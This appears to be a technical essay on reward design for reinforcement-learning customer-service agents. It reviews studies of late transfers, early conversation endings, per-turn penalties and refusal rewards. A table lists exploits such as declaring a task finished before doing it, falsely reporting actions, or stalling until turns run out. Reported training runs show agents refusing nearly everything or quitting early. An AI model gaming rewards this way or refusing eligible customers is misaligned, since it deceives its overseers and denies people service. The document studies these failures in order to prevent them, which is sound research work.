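If an agent is penalized too heavily for transfers, it may keep customers it can't help. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied late transfers in a field experiment that Alibaba ran on its shopping platform Taobao in August 2024. The company randomly assigned 302 of 647 service workers to supervise an AI agent on routine chats while still handling other chats themselves.

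In this experiment, a monitoring program, not the agent, escalated a chat if the request was beyond the agent's abilities or the customer seemed frustrated. Workers could also step in on their own initiative. Wang and colleagues compared each chat with a similar one that a human had handled from the start.

| What happened | Chats | Duration | Repeat contact within seven days | Rating (out of 5) |
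|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated for a technical reason | 4,879 | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Worker stepped in | 1,362 | +10% | −3.2 points | −0.52 |
| Escalated because of frustration | 954 | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| No escalation | 3,874 | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |

(The durations are converted from the logarithmic changes that Wang and colleagues report. The fall in repeat contact after workers stepped in was only weakly significant.)

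Escalations for frustration tended to come late in the chat and had the worst results. After taking over these chats, workers sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with 10.0 after a technical escalation, and did less to seek information or offer solutions. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers make less effort when a conversation already seems beyond rescue, and recommend that they step in earlier.

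That advice is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish how much harm the delay caused. Chats enter the frustration group because they are already going badly. The human-handled comparison chats had similar customers and problems, but Wang and colleagues didn't select them for frustration. Some of the frustrated customers would have been unhappy whoever replied, so the comparison probably overstates the effect of a late transfer. Ratings also fell by 0.86 in chats with no escalation, even though repeat contact didn't clearly change, so some customers may have disliked talking to the AI.

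Random assignment gives better evidence on how the AI agent affected the workers' other chats. Customers rated those chats 0.09 points higher than the control group's, and workers switched away from them less often. Needless transfers would take up some of the attention that made this improvement possible.

The experiment suggests that a grader used in training should assess when a transfer happens as well as whether it was warranted. τ-bench's database check gives the same score to a transfer in the third message and one in the thirtieth.

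### Fewer offers of a human, about as many handoffs

An agent can also mention human help without transferring the user. Airbnb's support assistant used to have one model decide what to do and write the reply, so it could offer a human agent without making a routing decision. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement that separates the two jobs. A large model makes the decisions and must call a specific tool to escalate, while a smaller model writes the reply and can't start an escalation.

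Airbnb tested the new system on 1,346 users and kept 1,328 others on the old one. "Soft" escalations, in which the assistant offers to connect the user to a human, fell from 9.56% to 2.49% of turns. "Hard" escalations, in which it routes the user to a human on request, fell from 5.60% to 3.08%. The rate of actual handoffs fell only from 8.56% to 8.20%. The handoff rate can exceed the hard-escalation rate partly because hard escalations exclude cases that safety filters automatically send to a human.

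Soft escalation, measured by counting offers of human help, fell by 74%, but the human team's workload stayed about the same. The share of users who solved their problem without a human rose by 5.1 percentage points, but the uncertainty range extended from a 2-point fall to a 12-point rise.

Zhao and colleagues at Airbnb treat the steady handoff rate as evidence against under-escalation. It is reassuring, but the rate could stay steady even if different users were getting through. They also ran about 1,000 past turns through both systems, which gives better evidence. The new system made the right escalation decision 97.3% of the time, and the old one 96.3%. Airbnb also has safeguards that don't depend on the model's judgement. Separate filters send safety-related cases to humans, users can ask for a human at any turn, and staff follow up on flagged conversations.

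The escalation tool records a reason for each transfer, so reviewers can check whether the cases transferred for a given reason needed a human. Missed transfers leave no such record, so reviewers have to find them by reading conversations that the agent did not transfer.

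## Ending the conversation early

Unlike a transferred customer, who still reaches somebody who can help, a customer whose conversation ends early has to start again and may not find out for days that nobody cancelled the ticket. In a simulation the customer never comes back, so the reward doesn't include this harm.

### Who ends a simulated conversation

*LOGIGEN* (2026) describes a system that generates service tasks and trains agents on them. A conversation ends when the simulated customer produces a stop marker, when it has strayed too far from the task to recover, or when it reaches the limit of 50 turns. Other set-ups let the agent end the conversation itself, and a transfer usually ends it too.

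| What ends the conversation | How an agent could exploit it |
|---|---|
| The agent declares the task finished | Declare it before doing the work |
| The customer produces a stop marker | Send a message that sounds final, or report an action it never took |
| The turn limit | Ask for unnecessary details until the turns run out |
| An error limit or a detected deviation | Make the errors that trigger it |

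An agent that ends the conversation early gets no credit from a database check if it should have changed a record. Ending early becomes attractive when doing nothing earns credit, as on many airline tasks, or when each additional turn is penalized.

When an agent can end the conversation itself, a test program can ask it to confirm first. *Evolving Agent Interfaces* (2026) describes such a check for computer tasks rather than customer service. When the agent replies without a tool call, which would normally end the task, the program asks it to answer "DONE" if it has finished and to carry on otherwise. This should catch accidental endings, but an agent that has learned to quit can still answer "DONE".

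Simulated customers sometimes leave unprompted. In 3 of the 20 simulator errors that Barres and colleagues classified in the shop tasks, the customer stopped right after approving a change, before the agent could make it. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) describes a customer who approves both a new address and a different speaker. The agent updates the address, then asks again about the speaker. The customer replies "yes" and ends the conversation in the same message. The researchers class this as the simulator's mistake, although the agent already had approval for both changes and had no obvious need to ask twice.

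Such errors may now be fairly rare. Annotators for *τ-Knowledge* (2026), a later service test in the same family, read 194 conversations and found only 4 in which the customer made an error that could have prevented success. But an agent trained against one customer model for hundreds of steps can find weaknesses that ordinary testing misses.

In *LOGIGEN*, the researchers trained a Qwen model twice with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer, once with very predictable replies and once with more varied ones. The agent trained with predictable replies earned higher rewards in training, and its score on shop tasks stayed high when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer. When GPT-4.1 played the customer, the same agent's score peaked after 600 to 700 steps and then fell sharply, and the agent trained with varied replies eventually overtook it. The researchers suspect that the first agent had learned phrasings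 that draw hints or favourable replies. They don't report whether it also learned to draw stop markers.

Stricter rules for the simulated customer can keep a vague message such as "I'll take care of that for you" from ending the conversation. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), the revised instructions for τ²-bench's customer allow it to stop only after the agent has reported an actual outcome (success, failure or a transfer). A false report of success or failure still meets this condition. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) adds a separate checker that rejects an ending if, for example, the customer leaves before the agent can make the booking.

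Auditing the customer model has a similar gap. The auditor in *ARGUS* (2026) checks whether the simulated customer raised all its goals before leaving. It counts a goal as satisfied once the customer has asked for it, even if the agent replied that the system was offline. This is a sensible way to grade the customer, but it doesn't detect when an agent invents an outage.

### What another turn costs

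Developers have long penalized dialogue agents for each turn to keep conversations short. In *BBQ-Networks*, Lipton, Li and colleagues (2017) gave a movie-booking agent 40 points for success, −10 for failure and −1 per turn. *Dialogue Learning with Human Teaching and Feedback* (2018) used a positive reward for success, zero for failure and a penalty per turn. In *Dialogue Telemetry* (2026), an agent that gathers information receives a penalty for each turn and 10 points for finishing within 25 turns.

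Let p be the agent's chance of success, n the number of turns it needs to finish and c the cost of each turn. If success earns 1 and failure earns 0, continuing to the end is worth p − cn. Stopping after m turns without finishing is worth −cm. Continuing therefore pays if

$$p > c\,(n-m)$$

Suppose success earns a reward of 1, each turn carries a penalty of 0.05, and the task takes 12 turns. For an agent with a 50% chance of success, the expected reward is 0.50 − 0.60 = −0.10 if it continues and −0.05 if it stops after one turn. Continuing has the higher expected reward only when the chance of success is above 55%.

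Penalizing failure as well can help, provided that quitting counts as a failure. With a reward R for success and a penalty F for failure, the threshold becomes c(n − m)/(R + F). With Lipton and colleagues' rewards and a 12-turn dialogue, the threshold is 11/50, or 22%. If the agent could avoid the failure penalty by ending politely after one turn, the threshold would be 42%.

The threshold also falls as the conversation goes on. In the 12-turn example, once an agent has used six turns, only the remaining six count against continuing, so it should continue if the chance of success is above 30%. The pressure to stop is greatest at the beginning, when the agent knows least about the case.

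The agent can also continue for a few turns before deciding whether to quit. Suppose two more turns would reveal whether it will succeed. It could then finish if it will, for a net reward of 0.40, or stop after three turns if it won't, for −0.15. With a 50% chance of success, this plan has an expected reward of 0.125. It beats stopping after one turn whenever the chance of success is above 18%. A penalty of 0.05 per turn is therefore a weak reason to end the conversation before opening the reservation.

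GRPO can teach an agent to end conversations early anyway. Suppose all eight rollouts of a difficult task fail, seven after 12 turns and one because the agent quit after the first. Without a per-turn penalty, all eight score 0 and the model learns nothing from them. With the penalty, the shortest rollout scores highest and gets an advantage of +2.65. The size of the penalty cancels out, as λ does, so 0.0005 a turn has the same effect as 0.05.

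Lipton and colleagues' agents, which learned by a different method, faced the same problem. None of the methods booked a movie until the researchers added dialogues from a simple rule-based agent that succeeded 18.3% of the time. Without those examples, every dialogue scored −10 minus its length, so the agents could improve their scores only by failing sooner. They could also choose a "closing" action, though Lipton and colleagues don't report whether the agents came to overuse it.

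A per-turn penalty is more dangerous when agents also get credit for inaction. On τ-bench's airline tasks, an agent that always judges eligibility correctly and carries out 60% of eligible requests scores 0.75. If every task takes 12 turns and each turn is penalized 0.05, its score falls to 0.15. An agent that ends every conversation after one turn gets 0.38 for inaction and loses 0.05, for a score of 0.33. The competent agent scores higher only if the penalty is below about 0.034 a turn.

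*Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) uses a milder penalty that starts later. Its web-search agent can run a fixed number of search rounds without penalty, after which the penalty grows with each extra round. If the first ten turns in the 12-turn example carried no penalty, continuing would be worthwhile whenever the chance of success was above 10%.

### Discounting, later errors and a final state worth zero

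Discounting multiplies a reward by a factor γ for every turn the agent takes to earn it. At γ = 0.95, a reward after 12 turns keeps 54% of its value. If quitting always earns zero, discounting can't make quitting better than trying. But suppose there is a 30% chance that the database should stay unchanged, so ending after one turn is worth 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285. A 50% chance of success after 12 turns is worth only 0.27. Discounting has raised the chance of success needed to make continuing worthwhile from 30% to 53%.

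The risk of penalties later in the conversation acts like a penalty on each turn. If each additional turn carries a 2% risk of a violation and λ is 2.5, the agent's expected loss is 0.05 per turn, the same as in the earlier example. At λ = 10, a 0.5% risk per turn gives the same expected loss.

*LOGIGEN* shows that penalties on individual turns needn't stop a service agent from finishing its work. Its training method lowers the advantage of any turn that breaks a rule or undoes progress, without raising it for turns that make progress. On its own, this would favour doing nothing. But the agent also earns a reward for completing the task. During reinforcement learning, the smaller of two models went from 53.5% to 71.8% success on τ²-bench.

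An agent has the strongest incentive to end early when every state has a negative reward except the final one, which is worth zero. It then does best by reaching the final state as fast as it can. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) describes this as termination bias. The paper deals with imitation learning rather than customer service. In this setup, a second program estimates the probability D that an expert would have taken a given step, and the agent's reward is log D, which is never positive. The agent therefore scores higher by ending the episode with one unconvincing step at D = 0.3 (−1.20) than by taking twelve convincing steps at D = 0.9 (−1.26).

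*DERAIL* (2020) includes a simple test for the bias. An agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state that ends the episode. When every reward is −1, it should end the episode immediately, and when every reward is +1, it should keep going. An algorithm biased toward stopping does well when the rewards are −1 but badly when they are +1.

The same could happen to a service agent whose judge scores each reply between −1 and 0. Adding 1 to every score would leave the ranking of replies unchanged but reward the agent for prolonging the conversation. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) describes a remedy in which the final state gets its own learned reward. This works less well when an episode can end in several ways and only some complete the task, because the agent may not learn to tell the endings apart.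 A service conversation can be resolved, refused, transferred or abandoned, so the agent would need a different final reward for each outcome.

### Agents that learned to finish too soon

*GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) contains the clearest report of a trained agent finishing early. A model had to move from one page of a simulated app to another, and it could either click an icon or declare the task complete. Early in one training run, its reward rose rapidly while its average output became much shorter.

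The researchers attribute the early endings to the way training rewarded the last turn. A successful task normally ended with "complete", so the model began choosing that action too early or too often instead of learning which icons to click. They narrowed the action space to mostly clicks, after which output length stayed stable and the reward rose more gradually.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The researchers describe a reward for these tasks of 1 for reaching the target page and 0 otherwise, so declaring the task complete on the wrong page should have earned nothing. The affected run may have rewarded the final action in some other way. The researchers also don't report how often the agent finished early, so the falling output length is only indirect evidence that it did.

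The agent had little reason to persist on long tasks. Even after the successful version of this training, it completed 98% of one-step routes but only 3% of seven-step routes. A service agent has the same incentive to quit difficult cases, but a developer can't just remove its options to refuse or transfer, because some customers need one or the other. τ-bench lets the agent end the conversation only by transferring the customer, and otherwise relies on the customer model to end it properly.

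Agents outside customer service have also learned to answer too soon. *SimpleTIR* (2025) studied models that solve problems by writing and running code over several turns. When a late turn failed, the training penalised the good early turns too, which pushed the model towards safer answers in a single turn. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) studied conversations where the user reveals the requirements gradually. Rewarding only the accuracy of the final answer reinforced the model's habit of answering before it had all the requirements.

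### Paying for extra turns

If agents stop too soon, a developer might try rewarding them for continuing. *FrameThinker* (He, Qu et al., 2025) tested this on a model that answers questions about long videos. On each turn, the model could request more frames, look up the frame number for a given time, or give its answer. A correct answer earned 1 point. Each turn before the answer earned a bonus of 0.2, with the total bonus capped at 0.6.

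At first the model took more turns, averaging over three. Around step 270, the number of turns collapsed. The model's written reasoning merely repeated the action it was about to take, and the model then gave a random answer. He and colleagues tried again with the bonus restricted to correct answers, but training collapsed sooner, around step 170.

The bonus may not be the only cause. He et al. trained without a KL anchor, and Chen et al.'s shop agent also became repetitive without one. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a longer conversation as a better one. A service agent rewarded for each turn could add turns by asking for the reservation number twice and confirming every detail separately.

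He and colleagues had more success when they gave the model a bonus for one informative action, looking up a frame number, but only if its answer was correct. They also gave zero reward to any rollout in which the model repeated an action or ignored information it had requested. After training, the model answered 56.1% of questions correctly on a video reasoning test, up from 27.8%.

They found that a reward for correct formatting could also make the model end early. When this reward was about as large as the reward for accuracy, the model learned to answer immediately. Even a guess earned the formatting points, while requesting frames risked a formatting error and a score of zero.

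### Training the decision to stop

A developer can train the agent to recognise when it has enough information, instead of rewarding more or fewer turns. *CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) did this with simulated medical interviews. One model asked the patient questions, another decided after each answer whether to stop, and a third made the diagnosis. The researchers ran the diagnosing model on every partial interview to measure its success rate at each possible stopping point.

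The researchers looked for a single question and answer that raised the success rate by at least 50%. They then copied the interview but replaced the final question and answer so that the success rate was below 30%. The two interviews were the same length and identical up to the last exchange, but stopping was right in only one of them. (Matched pairs for refusal apply the same idea to eligibility.) GPT-4o explained the right decision for each example, and the researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen model on the results.

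When the same model was trained on an equal number of ordinary examples instead, it became more likely to stop as an interview went on, regardless of what the patient had said. In three example interviews, the models trained on pairs stopped mostly where the success rate jumped. On 100 new cases from the same sources, CaRT found the best stopping point more often than either ordinary training or a rule that always stopped after a fixed number of questions.

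On 200 cases from dermatology, a field outside its training, CaRT beat the fixed rule by a smaller margin. The untrained model and the one trained on ordinary examples both did worse than the fixed rule. CaRT also improved accuracy on competition mathematics while using less text, although there the pairs differed by a longer stretch of reasoning.

The written explanations made stopping decisions steadier over an interview and improved overall results, but the model trained without them did better in a test on 102 interviews built from pairs. It made the right decision 84.9% of the time, compared with 66.3% for full CaRT and 56.7% for the untrained model. Liu and colleagues suspect that the version without explanations had overfitted to familiar kinds of cases. Adding reinforcement learning tended to make the interviews longer.

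A customer-service version of CaRT could use two conversations in which the agent calls a cancellation tool. The tool confirms the cancellation in one and returns an error in the other. The agent should tell the customer that the booking is cancelled only in the first, and keep working in the second. In CaRT, a separate model chooses the questions, but a service agent both asks the questions and decides when to stop, so it could learn to avoid questions that might create more work.

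### When an ending is legitimate

To tell a proper ending from an early one, a grader needs explicit conditions. For ordinary conversations, these would be reasonable:

- the agent has carried out, correctly refused or transferred every request the customer made;
- it has reported each outcome truthfully;
- the customer has had a chance to reply and has confirmed that nothing remains.

For the 21-hour booking, the agent can close the conversation once the tool has confirmed the cancellation and the customer has acknowledged it. Customers often leave without replying, so a real system also needs a time limit. A grader shouldn't blame the agent for a customer's silence if the agent has met the other conditions.

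Abuse can justify ending a conversation with a request still open, but only after clear warnings. In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end chats in its consumer apps and published similar conditions for using it. Claude may end a chat as a last resort, after repeated attempts to redirect an abusive user have failed, or when a user asks it to. It should not do so if the user may be at risk of harming themselves or others. Anthropic introduced the feature mainly out of concern for the models' possible welfare rather than for customer service, but the requirement to try other responses first suits customer service too.

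A developer who rewards an agent for ending abusive conversations must make sure the grader checks for actual abuse. Otherwise the agent could learn to treat any angry customer as abusive. Customers have good reason to be angry when an agent wrongly refuses them, so an agent prone to blanket denial could provoke anger and then use it as grounds to end the conversation.

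## Rewards that make the shortcuts unprofitable

Under the rewards used so far, an agent loses λ for acting on an ineligible request but scores 0 for refusing an eligible one, the same as if it had tried and failed. The simplest way to discourage refusing is to penalize that mistake too.

### A charge for missed service

Let m be the amount subtracted when the agent refuses an eligible request. If the request is eligible with probability q, refusing is worth (1 − q) − mq on average. Attempting is then worth more when

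$$q > \frac{1+\lambda}{1+\lambda+s+m}$$

where s is again the chance that the agent executes an eligible request correctly. With λ = 2 and s = 0.6, a charge of 2 lowers the threshold from 0.83 to 0.54. The customer whose "family matter" has an 80% chance of being a covered illness now gets the refund. Any charge above 0.15 would have been enough in that case.

The charge also changes which habit earns the most reward across a set of tasks. The next table uses τ-bench's airline mix, in which 62% of requests are eligible, and the same λ and s. "Judging" means acting on a judgement of eligibility that is right 75% of the time.

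| m | Threshold for attempting | Refusing everyone | Judging | Attempting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.37 | −0.39 |
| 1 | 0.65 | −0.24 | 0.22 | −0.39 |
| 2 | 0.54 | −0.86 | 0.06 | −0.39 |
| 5 | 0.35 | −2.72 | −0.40 | −0.39 |
| 10 | 0.22 | −5.82 | −1.18 | −0.39 |

With a penalty of 1 or 2, judging each request scores clearly higher than refusing everyone. Above about 4.9, attempting every request scores best, even though doing so breaks the policy document on 38% of them.

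A developer can choose m by comparing the two mistakes. Acting on an ineligible request earns the agent 1 + λ less reward than correctly refusing it, and refusing an eligible request earns s + m less than attempting it. If the mistakes are equally bad, as they roughly are for the airline ticket, m should be 2.4 here, which gives a threshold of 0.5.

The penalty has to cover every exit action. If m = 2 applies only to refusals, and a transfer still earns a fixed 0.2 with no penalty when it is needless, the agent does best by transferring whenever q is between 0.27 and 0.85. The penalty meant to fix blanket denial has then caused reflexive escalation. A penalty of 1 for needless transfers narrows that range to 0.40–0.61, where the agent is actually unsure. The penalty for quitting should be at least as large as the one for refusing, since quitting leaves the customer no better off.

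Under GRPO, even a small penalty for wrongly refusing has a large effect once attempts are rare. Suppose one rollout in eight attempts an eligible cancellation and botches it, while the other seven refuse. Without the penalty, all eight score 0 and the model learns nothing. With a penalty of any size, the botched attempt scores highest and gets an advantage of +2.65. Of a hundred rare attempts on the airline tasks, 62 would then push the model towards attempting and 38 against, compared with 37 and 38 without the penalty. This might be enough to break an agent's habit of refusing. But it also reinforces botched attempts, so the grader should count a change to the wrong record as a violation.

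No published run appears to have trained a service agent with such a penalty, so these numbers are predictions. They also depend on an answer key that correctly marks which requests are eligible. When the key is wrong, as it was for some of the original airline tasks, the agent receives the penalty for refusing correctly.

### Paying only for the finished task

A developer can also remove every reward except the one for completing the task. In *MUA-RL*, Zhao and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a completed task and 0 for anything else, with no credit for well-formed or successful tool calls. They argue that elaborate rewards discourage trial and error, and that leaving out a formatting reward prevents the agent from exploiting it.

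Their largest agent, with 32 billion parameters, improved from 36.0% to 46.5% on the airline tasks and from 58.9% to 72.6% on the shop tasks, both of which it had trained on. It also improved from 19.3% to 28.3% on τ²-bench's telephone tasks, which were not part of its training. Calls to the transfer tool fell, and conversations grew longer early in training before settling at 21 to 23 turns, so the agents weren't learning to quit early.

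The fall in transfers is encouraging, but the agent may have needed to make some of the transfers it no longer makes. The database check scores a transfer the same as a refusal, so this reward doesn't teach the agent to keep the transfers customers need.

Paying only for the finished task discourages exits only if the grader doesn't count inaction as finishing. Here it often did. Because Zhao and colleagues dropped the check on the agent's messages, a silent agent would have passed at least 20 of the 50 airline tasks and 11 of the 115 shop tasks. (Those are the tasks passed by the test program that changed nothing and recited all the data it could reach.)

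Their agents didn't take advantage of this. The smallest one scored 29.5% on the airline tasks after training, less than the 38% that an empty reply gets. The task mix probably kept it from learning to do nothing, because inaction would have passed only about 19% of the shop and airline tasks combined, and the agent was already completing about 29% before reinforcement learning began. It had also trained on some 2,000 worked examples and faced no violation penalty. A developer who trains a weak agent on the airline tasks alone wouldn't have the protection of the shop tasks.

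### Rewards for single steps

An all-or-nothing reward gives the model little to learn from when most rollouts fail, so developers are tempted to reward useful intermediate steps too. In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) found that step rewards that seem sensible can make the agent perform worse. They trained on the original airline tasks and tested on the 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench, running each one four times.

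The first scheme gave 1 point for a tool call that matched the reference solution, at least 0.5 for a near match, 0.3 for any look-up and 0.1 for any other change to a record. It deducted small amounts for errors and repeated calls. The larger of the two models passed 58% of trials before this training and 54% after it. When trained with a reward for the outcome only, it passed 68%.

Modecrua and colleagues attribute 70% of that 14-point gap to the lower learning rate in the run with step rewards, so the rewards themselves account for only part of it. Another outcome-only run, using plain GRPO and many more training steps, also ended at 54%. Outcome rewards evidently don't guarantee success either.

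The step rewards at first discouraged look-ups that the agent needed, because in a failed rollout the low score for the outcome outweighed the small bonus for looking something up. The researchers then measured how well each kind of step separated successful rollouts from failed ones. Look-ups were about equally common in both, so the researchers cut their reward to 0. Changes to a record that weren't in the reference solution were more common in failures, so their reward went from 0.1 to −0.1. With these corrections and a revised calculation of advantages, the model passed 69.5% of 200 trials, only three more than with the outcome reward alone.

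This calibration can inherit the grader's mistakes. If the grader passes an agent that refuses without opening the reservation, look-ups will seem useless on refusal tasks. A developer should fix the grader before using its results to decide which steps to reward.

The corrected scheme discourages reflexive escalation a little. It classes the transfer tool with the tools that change records, so a transfer outside the reference solution carries a penalty of 0.1. A needless refusal in words carries no extra penalty. Modecrua and colleagues report one pass rate for all the airline tasks and don't separate those that need no action. The 54% could therefore come from an agent that had become passive and passed mostly those tasks, or from one that had become reckless and failed them.

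### Rewarding completeness as well as accuracy

Some rewards measure how much of an agent's activity was useful, which gives it a reason to do as little as possible. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ASTRA*, tested this on agents that answer questions by using tools. Each question breaks down into n sub-tasks. If the agent solves k of them with c tool calls, its precision is k/c and its recall is k/n. The F₁ score then simplifies to

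$$F_1 = \frac{2k}{n+c}$$

Here is how the three rewards score a question with four sub-tasks:

| What the agent does | Precision | Recall | F₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no calls | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solves one sub-task with one call, then stops | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Solves all four with 5 calls | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Solves all four with 20 calls | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

Rewarding precision alone favors making a single safe call and ending the conversation early. Another call raises expected precision only if its chance of solving a new sub-task is higher than the agent's precision so far, so after one perfect call no further call can help. Rewarding recall alone doesn't penalize extra calls. With F₁, another call raises the expected score if its chance of solving a new sub-task is above half the current score. Since F₁ is at most 1, a call that is more likely than not to solve a new sub-task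 always raises the expected score.

Tian and colleagues trained one agent on each reward, keeping everything else the same. The number of turns fell sharply under precision alone, and training later collapsed. Under recall alone, the number rose very sharply until training collapsed. Only the F₁ run stayed stable. They trained without a KL anchor, which may have made the collapses more likely. T-Tech's referral agent also served customers worse under precision alone than under F₁, though its training didn't collapse.

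For a service agent, precision could be the share of its database changes that were correct, and recall the share of the required changes that it made. The 45-hour booking requires no changes, so both measures are undefined for an agent that makes none, and a developer who gives full marks in that case again rewards inaction. Counting the look-up and a correct explanation as required sub-tasks avoids this, because an agent that refuses without doing them then loses marks.

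*ASTRA* provides little evidence about refusals. Its agents never talked to a simulated customer in training. On τ²-bench, the larger agent improved from 64.7% to 75.2% on the shop tasks and from 34.7% to 52.2% on the telephone tasks. Tian and colleagues left out the airline tasks, which most often call for a refusal, because of doubts about their answer keys.

### Steering the refusal rate during training

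The search agents that Zhang and colleagues trained from scratch refused nearly everything when refusing earned a fixed reward of 0.05. Their remedy is to vary the reward for refusing by question and over the course of training.

They first measure how often the model gets each training question right when it can't abstain. If that share is a, the starting reward for refusing is

$$1 - a^{\gamma}$$

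where γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1, and a is never taken as less than 0.05. For a question the model gets right half the time, refusing earns 0.5 at γ = 1 but only 0.13 at γ = 0.2. The model gains by answering if its accuracy is above 50% in the first case and above about 25% in the second.

The second part is a correction across the whole batch. The accuracy estimates imply an expected refusal rate, and if the model refuses more often than that, the reward for refusing falls, reaching −1 when it refuses everything. For example, if the expected rate is 20% and the model refuses 60% of the time, the reward of 0.13 becomes about −0.43, which is worse than the 0 it gets for a wrong answer. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to penalizing missed service.

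| Reward for refusing | Correct answers | Refusals | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Trained from scratch* | | | |
| None | 49.3% | 1.7% | 50.0% |
| Fixed at 0.05 | 0.0% | 99.9% | – |
| Adjusted, γ = 0.2 | 45.9% | 24.6% | 59.1% |
| *Started from worked examples* | | | |
| None | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
| Adjusted, γ = 0.25 | 50.9% | 22.5% | 66.4% |
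| Adjusted, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |

The adjusted reward helped most with agents trained from scratch, where it prevented the collapse. Among agents that started from worked examples, the adjusted reward with γ = 0.25 led to a similar refusal rate to the fixed reward of 0.2 and about two points more correct answers. That is a fairly small advantage for the extra work of estimating the model's accuracy on every question.

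The setting of γ matters a lot. With γ = 1, the agent trained from scratch refused 36% of questions but was right only 47.5% of the time when it answered, less often than the agent that had no reward for refusing. It refused more without getting better at choosing which questions to refuse. The correction also has to act early, because once every rollout in a group refuses, they all get the same score, however low, and GRPO has nothing to reinforce.

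This reward is unsuitable for customer service without changes. It gives an agent more reward for refusing requests it finds difficult, but a difficult request can still be eligible. Zhang and colleagues raise a related concern that their agent might refuse more often on topics that matter to under-represented groups, because models tend to know less about them.

In customer service, the target refusal rate could come from the answer key instead. If 38% of the training requests are ineligible, the batch correction could steer the agent towards refusing 38% of all requests. But an agent could hit that target by refusing customers at random, so each refusal still has to be scored on whether it was correct.

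*Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* trains a model on mathematics and coding problems, some of them made unsolvable by withholding part of the requirements. Abstaining earns 1 on the unsolvable problems and 0 on the solvable ones, where only a correct answer earns 1. The researchers also control the share of unsolvable problems. Correct abstention rose from 33.5% to 73.4%, while performance on problems revealed gradually rose from 62.6% to 75.1%, so the model didn't become cautious at the expense of solving problems.

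### Setting a limit on violations

Choosing λ by hand is difficult because the right value depends on the agent's skill and the mix of tasks. In constrained training, the developer instead sets a limit, such as violations in at most 2% of conversations, and the training procedure adjusts λ to meet it, raising the penalty while the agent is over the limit and lowering it while the agent is under.

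The usual adjustment tends to overshoot. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain that this happens because λ adds up past excesses. It keeps rising until the cost is back at the limit, so the penalty is heaviest just when the agent has started to comply. The cost then falls well below the limit, λ drops, and the cycle repeats. They adjust λ using PID control, a standard engineering method for keeping a machine at a set level, which also accounts for how far over the limit the agent is now and how fast that is changing. This damped the swings in their tests on simulated robots.

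Overshooting could do more lasting damage to a service agent. A period of heavy penalties may teach it to refuse everyone, and lowering λ afterwards may not undo that. In Che and colleagues' experiments, a model that stopped answering questions didn't start again for thousands of steps.

*Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used PID control to train an agent that handles food delivery complaints at Meituan, a Chinese delivery company. The agent can offer vouchers as compensation, with a limit of 30% of conversations. The main reward was the simulated customer's satisfaction score, from 1 to 5, at the end of the conversation. A judge also scored each turn for things like empathy and compliance.

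With no penalty, the smaller of the two agents gave vouchers in 38.8% of conversations and had a satisfaction score of 2.60. A fixed penalty reduced the voucher rate to only 24.6%, and satisfaction fell to 2.52, the lowest of the group. Under PID control, the voucher rate ended at 30.8%, just over the limit, with satisfaction at 2.74. A simpler adjustment of λ left the rate at 34.5%.

The fixed penalty shows on a small scale how too large a λ can make an agent hold back. But the comparison covers only one fixed value, and a smaller one might also have ended close to 30%. The voucher rates are stronger evidence than the satisfaction scores, which are close together given that the score of 2.74 varied by about 0.10 between tests. Giving vouchers often wasn't enough to satisfy customers, since GPT-4.1 gave them in 70% of conversations and scored 1.91.

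An agent can meet a limit like this by doing nothing. One that never gives a voucher has a cost of 0, and so does one that refuses every cancellation. Once the cost is below the limit, λ falls towards 0, so any incentive to help customers has to come from the task reward. In Gao and colleagues' training, that incentive came from the customer's satisfaction, because an agent that dismisses customers gets poor scores.

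The database check on the airline tasks would do much less to discourage refusals. An agent that can't tell eligible requests from ineligible ones, and is allowed to break the policy in at most 2% of conversations, can attempt only about 5% of requests. It loses nothing by refusing the rest, because refusing everyone scores slightly higher on these tasks than attempting everything, even without a penalty. The task reward has to be clearly higher for helping an eligible customer than for refusing one, for instance through the charge m.

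Rewarding satisfaction has the opposite weakness. A customer with a 45-hour booking may be happier with a forbidden refund than with a polite refusal, so this reward needs the limit to stop the agent from giving in. The limit controls how many vouchers the agent gives, but not who gets them. An agent could stay under 30% while compensating the most persistent customers and ignoring those whose food never arrived.

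### Blocking forbidden actions in the tools

The developer may not need a heavy penalty if the tools block forbidden actions. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* describes FORGE, a program that checks each tool call against formal rules before it runs. If the agent tries to cancel the 45-hour booking, the program blocks the call and returns the reason to the agent. The conversation then continues, and the agent can explain the refusal to the customer or try something else.

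FORGE was tested on τ²-bench with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, without further training of the models. It blocked at least one call in 68 of 600 airline trials, and the agent still succeeded in 52 of those (76.5%). On the shop tasks, the agent succeeded in 108 of 131 such trials (82.4%). Overall success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the shop tasks. GPT-5.2 gained the most, rising from 63.0% to 77.5% on the airline tasks, while Gemini's success rate fell slightly in both settings.

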